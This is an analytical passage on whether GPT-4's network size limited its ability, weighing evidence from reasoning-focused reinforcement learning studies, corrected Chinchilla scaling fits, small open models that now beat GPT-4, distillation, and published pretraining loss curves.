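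Even if GPT-5.1 were confirmed to have descended from GPT-4o, that would not settle what the original GPT-4's weights could have done. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its comparison because it probably had a different base model from the original GPT-4, and GPT-4o came later than Turbo. The most direct test of the strong version of the argument would be a version of the original GPT-4 with the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1, but OpenAI has never released one.

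### Progress with and without reasoning models

Post-training also seems to have sped up progress across the field. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set new records on its index without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and found that scores rose by 6 points a year. For record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by 14 points a year. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already nearly 5 points above the other one, equivalent to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

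The two rates reflect more than post-training, because developers also built new base models over those years. Claude Fable 5 surely has a different base model from o1-mini. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds that three other changes came within a few months of one another: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and users spent more computation on each answer. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so something else may have contributed.

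The faster progress may also be narrower than the index suggests. In the 2026 report, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, and those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Both subjects suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. However, Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a modest change.

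If the weak version is true, we would expect a faster rise after a change in training, but larger networks could have produced part of the speedup. The trend provides little evidence for or against the strong version, because Epoch AI compared new models with old ones instead of retraining the old ones.

### How few parameters tuning needs to change

R1 shows that post-training can greatly improve a base model, but not whether the training taught the model new skills or brought out existing ones. The people who build these models describe post-training both ways. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning "teaches"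 models to solve science problems and write code.

One way to test whether further training adds ability is to limit how many parameters it can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, tuning 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, with all the others fixed, recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Tuning a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across several model families and kinds of task, and for reasoning models.

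One hundred parameters of 16 bits each hold 1,600 bits, about as much as two sentences of plain text, so the rest of the network must already contain most of what the task needs. This is some of the best evidence for the strong version, which allows for light tuning.

But closing half of the gap may not mean gaining half of an ability. A base model that answers a question with another question scores zero even if it knows the answer, and a very small change could fix this. The measure also takes full fine-tuning as its upper limit. If fine-tuning raises a model from 20% to 60%, recovering 95% of the gap brings it to 58%, and we learn nothing about how to reach 90%. So even if a few parameters can reproduce ordinary fine-tuning, they may not be able to reproduce R1's training.

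### When the base model catches up

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning enables models to solve new problems. They compared base models with their trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions did much better with one attempt or a few. With enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and in many cases overtook them.

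Training can make a model far more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. Training raises the chance to 90% for 60 of the problems but lowers it to zero for the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves 8 on average and the trained model solves 54. But the trained model can never solve more than 60, and with 14 attempts at each problem, the base model overtakes it. With 100 attempts, the base model solves almost 80.

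Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites related work by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, who varied the pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated a model's answers on patterns learned from those data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly writes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it.

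Allowing many attempts can also overstate a base model's ability, because some correct answers will be lucky. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the successful attempts on hard problems. For most of the problems they checked, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning, so luck alone does not explain their result.

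If Yue and colleagues are right, the strong version gains some support, because the solutions were already in the weights and reinforcement learning made the model produce them reliably enough to be useful. But their conclusion also limits how much reinforcement learning could add under the weak version. If GPT-4's base model could not do some kind of work in any reasonable number of attempts, reinforcement learning would not have enabled it to. A network of the same size would have needed different pretraining, or examples from a more capable source. Yue and colleagues did find that a base model could learn to solve new problems by imitating a stronger model.

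### Longer training and new combinations of skills

Critics replied that the training runs had been too short or too narrow. Researchers at Nvidia trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of problems, including logic puzzles. The original model failed some of the puzzles however many attempts they gave it, while the trained model almost always solved them. Training helped most on the kinds of problems the original model had been worst at. The original model had already learned to reason by imitating R1, so the experiment does not show what long training would do for an ordinary base model.

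Earlier training can also affect the result of reinforcement learning. Qu describes an experiment in which Rachit Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. When they first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning mainly made its existing answers more consistent. Reinforcement learning could also increase the share of problems the model solved within many attempts if they skipped that stage. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from the usual order of training rather than reinforcement learning itself.

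Lifan Yuan and colleagues designed tasks in which they knew exactly which skills a model had. They taught a model to apply individual functions, such as f and g, but never showed it how to work out f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine the functions, and it could use the new skill in other settings. This counts as learning something new because a model can know the parts of a solution without being able to combine them. In *Canon Layers at Scale*, Allen-Zhu predicted that a short later stage of training would not teach models to combine facts without written reasoning. Yuan's result qualifies that prediction by showing that reinforcement learning can teach some combinations, at least when a model can write out its steps.

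### Complete solutions and component skills

Qu argues that these results conflict only if we expect a single answer for every model and task. What reinforcement learning can do depends on two properties of the model before training: how often it produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts, and how well it performs each component skill when told which operation to carry out. Qu measures the second by the lowest success rate among the components, since a single missing skill can block the whole solution. A model that manages three necessary steps 99%, 95% and 20% of the time scores 20%.

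This leads to different expectations for three situations:

- Amplification: the model has the component skills and sometimes solves the whole problem. Reinforcement learning should make it succeed more often.
- Limited by composition: the model has the skills but almost never combines them correctly. Reinforcement learning may work if the model occasionally succeeds, and otherwise needs help from examples or easier problems.
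- Limited by acquisition: the model lacks at least one of the skills, so it probably needs other training first.

Qu tested the idea on three small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They had to apply sequences of two simple operations to five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten. Starting from 12345, F gives 23451, and G then gives 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu gave copies of the models different amounts of practice with the operations, both alone and in combination, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

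| Practice before reinforcement learning | One attempt, before | 64 attempts, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

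The model that had practised F and G separately performed each perfectly on its own, yet it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning did not help, because there were no correct attempts to reward. It began to work once the model had trained on 100 examples that combined F and G. It then raised the model's score both on one attempt and on 64, so the model could solve problems that it had previously failed on every attempt. After 300 combined examples, the model could already solve most of the problems, and reinforcement learning mainly made it more consistent, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

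Reinforcement learning can work even when a model very rarely succeeds beforehand. Gemma-3-1B also failed every test problem after practising the two operations separately, but reinforcement learning raised its average score on a single attempt to 47.6%. Qu later checked the training problems and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma could solve 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. A score of zero on a test therefore doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will fail.

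Testing skills separately can also mislead. The copies that had learned G only from 300 combined examples almost never performed it correctly when asked for it alone, although they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their single-attempt scores to between 17% and 40%, but someone who had tested only the separate skills would have concluded that these models did not know G and expected the training to fail. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring component skills improves predictions beyond checking how often a model finds a complete solution.

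For harder problems, Qu suggests giving a model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish. If it succeeds 2% of the time alone but 60% with three steps provided, it probably has trouble finding or connecting the steps rather than carrying out the remaining ones. Nobody has shown that this approach works for large models or for realistic problems, where there may be many ways to divide a solution into parts.

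If the same principle holds at GPT-4's size, reinforcement learning would have helped with only some of the model's failures. In the Game of 24, GPT-4's ordinary written attempts succeeded often enough to give the training plenty to reward, so reinforcement learning alone could probably have made GPT-4 much more reliable. GPT-4 failed all ten attempts on about a third of the programming problems with lists that start from 1. It might have solved some of these with more attempts, but others might have needed worked examples first.

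Multiplying nine-digit numbers is a less promising case. GPT-4 never got an answer right in tests by Deng and colleagues, so reinforcement learning on those problems alone would probably have had nothing to reward. Developers could have started with shorter numbers, which GPT-4 often multiplied correctly, or trained it on worked solutions, as Deng and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small. Either approach would have left the number of parameters unchanged, as the weak version requires, but would have taught GPT-4 to do something it could not do reliably with its original weights.

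## Smaller models that overtook GPT-4

If better training could have made GPT-4's network much more capable, we would expect later, better-trained networks to match GPT-4 at a smaller size. They now do, at a tiny fraction of its size. An open model with 4 billion parameters scores twice as high as the original GPT-4 on a difficult science test and about as high on a test of general knowledge. This is the main evidence for the weak version of the argument, but how strong the evidence is depends on how developers made the small models so good.

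### Gopher and Chinchilla

Because training compute grows with both parameters and tokens, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers roughly followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

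Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice by training more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that a network twice as large should be trained on twice as much text. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it relied on losses measured partway through long training runs, before the learning rate had come down. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss.

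The new rule implied that Gopher was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and a network with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. On MMLU it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Gopher's lower score came from its training, since with four times as many parameters it almost certainly had room for whatever Chinchilla learned.

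### A formula for size and text

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the pretraining losses of their networks. For N parameters and D training tokens,

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens of training text.

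According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 has about 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Under the formula with the coefficients published in 2022, GPT-4's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited training text adds 0.09. By this estimate, training GPT-4 on more text could have lowered its loss more than enlarging the network.

The estimate did not survive a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to change GPT-4's text term from 0.075 to 0.087. The original fitting program had also stopped before it found the best coefficients. The new fit is

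L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

For GPT-4, N^0.348 is about 9,600 and D^0.366 about 63,000, so size accounts for 0.05 of the loss and text for 0.03. The corrected formula gives these results for four models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
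| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4 (as reported) | 280 billion active | 13 trillion | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.90 |

GPT-3 and Gopher were clearly trained on too little text. GPT-4 was trained on 46 tokens per active parameter, while the corrected fit recommends about 20, so more text of the same kind would have added little. If a network of GPT-4's size could have done much better, the improvement would have had to come mainly from better text and better methods.

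The numbers for GPT-4 are only a rough guide because its reported active parameter count is 17 times that of the largest network in the fit, and it trained on 26 times as much text as any of those networks. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the formula's errors are three to seven times as large far outside the range of the fitted data as inside it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) also reports that a fit extrapolates reliably only if its networks cover a wide enough range of tokens per parameter.

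The networks used to fit the formula were also dense, while GPT-4 was probably a mixture of experts. If we enter all 1.8 trillion of its parameters instead of only the active ones, the loss due to size falls to 0.03, slightly less than the loss due to text. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether the shortage of parameters or of text was greater.

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. The formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 0.03 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU. The predicted loss for GPT-4 is only 0.11 lower than GPT-3's, and about nine-tenths of that difference comes from the extra text. Lowering the loss by 0.05 per token makes a typical 100-token passage about 150 (e⁵) times more probable.

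### How the leading models shrank

For about a year and a half after GPT-4, the best models seem to have become smaller. Erdil estimated in December 2024 that GPT-4o had around 200 billion total parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion.

OpenAI and Anthropic had not published these numbers, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. A chip has to read the active parameters from memory to produce each token, so smaller networks are faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 for a million tokens of output. GPT-4 Turbo, the model before it, ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used a model of the cost of running networks on chips rented at $3 an hour, and concluded that OpenAI would have needed a network about an eighth of GPT-4's size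 to offer GPT-4o profitably at that speed and price.

Prices also depend on profit margins, and speed depends on software, so Erdil warned that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even an error that large would leave GPT-4o smaller than GPT-4. Open models give firmer evidence because anyone can count their parameters. By late 2024, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion both did better overall than the original GPT-4.

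GPT-4o was better than GPT-4, but not by a huge margin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. GPT-4o is perhaps a ninth the size of GPT-4, yet its score is higher by about a sixth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Erdil thinks commercial demand was a major reason for the change. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted far more users than expected, it became worthwhile to train a smaller network for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of use. Models that write long reasoning made small networks even more attractive, because users had to wait for thousands of extra tokens.

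Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. At least some open models now have more total parameters than GPT-4. Qwen, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has released one with 2.4 trillion parameters, but only 95 billion of them are active, about a third of the number reported for GPT-4.

### Four billion parameters against 1.8 trillion

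The smallest models to beat GPT-4 are far smaller than GPT-4o. GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate-level multiple-choice science questions, gives the most direct comparison. The original GPT-4 scores 36% on it, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The table compares the original GPT-4 with small open models available in late 2026. The Qwen and Gemma models reasoned in writing before answering.

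| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU (GPT-4) or MMLU-Redux (others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 40% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 52% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 billion (2.3 billion without lookup tables) | 43% | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion (4.5 billion without lookup tables) | 59% | – |
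| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 76% | 89% |

The smallest model in the table that beats GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond is Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a thousandth of GPT-4's reported parameters but is well behind it on general knowledge. The smallest that at least matches GPT-4 on both tests is Qwen3.5-4B, with about 1/450 of GPT-4's total parameters and 1/70 of its active ones. Qwen reports that it scores 76.2% on GPQA Diamond and 88.8% on MMLU-Redux. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, so a lead of two or three points there may not be a real advantage.

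At the other end, Qwen reports 11.9% on GPQA for its 0.8-billion-parameter model. This is less than half the score expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The limit may soon move again, since *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced another family of models for people's own devices on 4 December.

Small models might score this well because they were trained on the test questions or similar ones. Testing them on new questions is a good way to check. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the 2026 AIME, whose questions appeared a year after the January 2025 cutoff for the models' pretraining data. Gemma 4 E2B got 37.5% right and E4B 42.5%. GPT-4 was never tested on that contest, but Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* lists it at 1% on a practice version of the AIME. Post-training on many similar problems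 surely helped the Gemma models, but they could not have memorised the answers in pretraining.

Models somewhat larger than these also beat GPT-4 when people judge the answers. On the website Arena, people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion for each token, had a rating of 1438 in June 2026. AI Stats lists the original GPT-4 at 1278. The 160-point gap means people would prefer the Gemma model's answer about 72% of the time. The ratings come from different dates, and people may reward a pleasant style, but a model can't get such a rating by memorising a test.

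Comparing two models of nearly equal size reveals more about training than comparing a small model with a huge one. Google's Gemma 4 31B is only about 15% larger than its Gemma 3 27B, but it scored 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, up from 20.8%, and 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, up from 42.4%. Google changed the design as well as the training, and added a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, but the extra parameters can hardly explain a fourfold rise in the AIME score. A 27-billion-parameter network was evidently far from its limit in 2025, so it would be surprising if GPT-4 had been near its own limit in 2023.

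### Long reasoning in place of a large network

Much of the small models' success comes from writing out long reasoning. Qwen reports that Qwen3.5-2B scores 79.6% on MMLU-Redux with written reasoning and 69.2% without it. GPT-4 was not trained to reason at length, so the small models differ from it in both their training and the number of computing steps they use.

The extra steps can cancel out the computation saved by using a smaller network. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a Chinese model, uses 2.77 billion parameters for each token and writes an average of 84,000 tokens per task. At two operations per parameter, that comes to about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per task. GPT-4, with 280 billion active parameters, would reach the same total after about 830 tokens, or a page and a half of text.

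This does not weaken the case that GPT-4 had enough parameters, because the small model's abilities still fit into a small network, and GPT-4's network could have gained from long reasoning too. But it limits what we can conclude about the strong version, because these scores don't show that GPT-4's original weights could have made good use of 84,000 tokens.

Size still matters a great deal within a family of models. On Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests difficult command-line tasks, Gemma 4 E2B succeeds 3% of the time, E4B 8% and the 31-billion-parameter model 36%. Parameters that are inactive most of the time also seem to help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses fewer parameters per token than E4B but has three times as many in total, and it scores 88.3% on the AIME, compared with 42.5% for E4B. So overtaking GPT-4 on examinations doesn't show that 4 billion parameters are enough for human-level work.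 Erdil suggested that small models may lose track of context in long texts, or lack the subtler pattern recognition that hard problems need.

### Learning from a larger model

Many small models learn partly from large ones, a method called distillation. In its simplest form, the large model writes answers and the small one trains on them as if they were ordinary text. The small model can also be trained to match the probabilities the large model gives to possible next tokens, which provides more information per token. For example, ordinary text shows only that "17 plus 25 is" continues with 42, while a large model might give 42 a probability of 0.90, 43 a probability of 0.04 and "about" a probability of 0.01. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models.

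Distilled models are evidence about capacity, even though a larger model had to be trained first. The claim about capacity concerns the best possible training, which can include good answers from a larger model. If a network with 4 billion parameters can learn an ability from those answers, the ability fits into 4 billion parameters.

The objection does work against a more practical form of the weak version, that OpenAI could have built a much better model of GPT-4's size in 2023, because no better model existed to learn from. If small networks can reach a given level only by copying larger ones, developers have to build the larger ones first, and extra parameters are useful for discovering abilities even if they are not needed to store them. By the same reasoning, a network of GPT-4's size could go well beyond GPT-4 only after something more capable had produced training data for it.

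R1 is good evidence that a larger teacher is not always necessary, since a model built from the same base wrote most of R1's training examples. But DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained far more from training on R1's outputs than from reinforcement learning, so very small networks may depend on teachers more than a network of GPT-4's size would.

Developers report that pretraining has improved too. Alibaba compared the base model of Qwen3.8-Flash, before any post-training, with an earlier base model three times its size, according to *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The smaller model, which has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion for each token, did better at academic questions, mathematics and programming, and cost nearly 90% less to train. Alibaba changed the design and the training at the same time, and may have included text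 written by other models in the training data, so the comparison does not show how much distillation contributed.

### Whether extra text replaces size

Small models also train on far more text per parameter than GPT-4 did, but replacing size with compute doesn't appear to fully explain their performance. Llama 3 8B trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, over 40 times GPT-4's ratio. Because the network is so small, its training still took only about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a twenty-fifth of what the reported figures imply for GPT-4. Even pretraining a 4-billion-parameter network on 100 trillion tokens would take only about a ninth of GPT-4's compute.

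These figures leave out the compute used for the teacher model, for generating synthetic training examples, and for reinforcement learning. For a heavily distilled model, these could make up most of the total. Erdil points out that a developer can use a lot of compute to generate each training token, which raises total compute without enlarging the network or the amount of text.

The corrected loss formula also implies that extra text can only partly make up for a smaller model. A model with half of GPT-4's active parameters would need about four times as much text to match its predicted loss, and so about twice the compute. A model with fewer than about 65 billion parameters could not match it even with unlimited text, because the loss due to its size alone would be too high. If that is even roughly right, Qwen3.5-4B did not overtake GPT-4 through longer training on the same kind of text.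 Either its text and training methods were much better than those of 2022, or the tests measure abilities that the average loss hardly reflects, and probably both are true. A small model can be worse than GPT-4 at predicting web pages and recalling rare facts but better at reasoning about a science question.

### The rate at which the required size falls

In 2024 Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" for how quickly small models improve. They define a model's density as

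density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference family of models would need to get the same test results. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 40-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 10. They found that the highest density among open models had doubled about every three and a half months.

Density can't have kept rising at this rate for the whole period since GPT-4, at least not for broad ability. If it had, it would have risen more than 7,000-fold between March 2023 and December 2026. Assuming GPT-4's density was typical of the best models of its time, a network with about 40 million parameters should now match GPT-4, which has 280 billion active parameters. Yet Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is twenty times larger than that network, falls far short of GPT-4. The rate is also only as reliable as the tests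 used to measure it, since training on similar questions raises a model's measured density just as a real improvement does.

Others measure progress by the compute needed to reach a given level. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score on their scale depends on its training compute F according to

C = k log F + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama family, which share a training method. This gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

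If developers take this sixfold yearly saving equally from parameters and text, the network shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six) each year. After three and three-quarter years, GPT-4's 280 billion active parameters become roughly 10 billion. Qwen3.5-4B is somewhat smaller, at about 4 billion, as expected for a model that probably benefited from distillation and extra text. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because a distilled model's training run doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher.

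The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates range from hardly any improvement to a factor of 50 a year, depending on which Llama family is used for k. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones.

An earlier estimate held that better methods reduced the compute needed for training about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could explain less than a 100-fold saving for small training runs, even after including methods it had not tested. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor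 of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

The rest seems to come from changes that help more as training scales up. The bigger one was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The other was Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They had to extrapolate a long way to get this result, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

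Developers had made both changes by the time GPT-4 came out, so neither explains why smaller models have overtaken it since. The finding matters more for estimates of how capable GPT-4's own network could have become. If later methods also work better on larger models, the improvements in 4-billion-parameter models understate what the same methods would do for a network of GPT-4's size. But those improvements overstate the effect if they come mostly from distillation, which needs a more capable teacher.

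## What loss curves and the largest models show about size

The small models that overtook GPT-4 are evidence that better training can make a fixed number of parameters much more capable, but not that extra parameters had stopped being useful. Developers kept building larger networks, the best known being OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In late 2026 both companies also published the pretraining losses of their models over several years, so outsiders can now compare how fast the base models and the finished models improved.

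### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far, without giving a parameter count. Karpathy wrote at the time that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. The price also suggests a very large network, though it is only a rough guide to size. A million output tokens cost $150, compared with $10 for GPT-4o and $60 for the original GPT-4.

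GPT-4.5 had no training in long written reasoning. OpenAI's launch results compared it with GPT-4o, which had none either, and with o3-mini, a small model that did:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (postgraduate science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

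GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, so the larger pretraining run seems to have improved reasoning as well as knowledge. But GPT-4.5 was also nine months newer, and OpenAI had improved its methods, so size can't account for all of the gain. In mathematics, reasoning training improved the small o3-mini far more than extra pretraining improved the huge GPT-4.5. On factual questions, however, o3-mini answered only about a quarter as many correctly as GPT-4.5.

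Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index adds internal tests to the public ones. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on it, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. If o3 does share GPT-4o's base model, later training and longer reasoning added 22 points to GPT-4o's score, compared with 10 from GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run. OpenAI could presumably have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training, but it never released such a version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT in August 2025.

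### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's index, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, this 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a better comparison for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic announced it only nine days later and the two models probably share many methods. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, while Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it. Mythos Preview cost $125 for a million tokens of output, five times as much as Opus, and Anthropic put it in a new tier above Opus. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Mythos Preview is a bigger network that received more training.

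Anthropic has not published parameter counts for Mythos or Opus, so how much bigger Mythos is can only be guessed. One guess is 10 trillion parameters for Mythos and 2 trillion for Opus. Opus 4.7 may also have been an older base model with newer post-training, in which case the two models also differed in their pretraining methods. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by its human researchers but did not describe them.

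METR later examined Anthropic's progress from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was still confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's progress to speed up.

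That finding doesn't rule out an effect of size. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the scores quite well. Mythos Preview may have been on the normal trend for training compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. In that case, compute did not grow unusually fast, but the model trained with more of it was still better. dprkay also noticed that the later models below the Mythos tier were improving even faster than the Mythos models, and suggested that they were learning from Mythos by distillation. If so, smaller networks had room for these abilities, although a larger one reached them first.

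Another explanation doesn't involve size. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic got to later. This could explain the steeper trend since late 2025. It doesn't explain the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 as well, since Anthropic could have used the new reinforcement learning on both.

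### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. He argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of text, and that a better predictor is also a better compressor. A million tokens would compress to about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91, and to about 137 kilobytes at 0.76. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team had similarly held that a model predicts unseen text well only if it has found structure in the world, so a small improvement in loss can greatly change what the model does.

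OpenAI measured all the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. If we turn each loss back into a probability, we get the chance that a model typically gave to the correct next token:

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
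| o3 | about 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Models with striking results in mathematics (2026) | near 0.76 | 47% |

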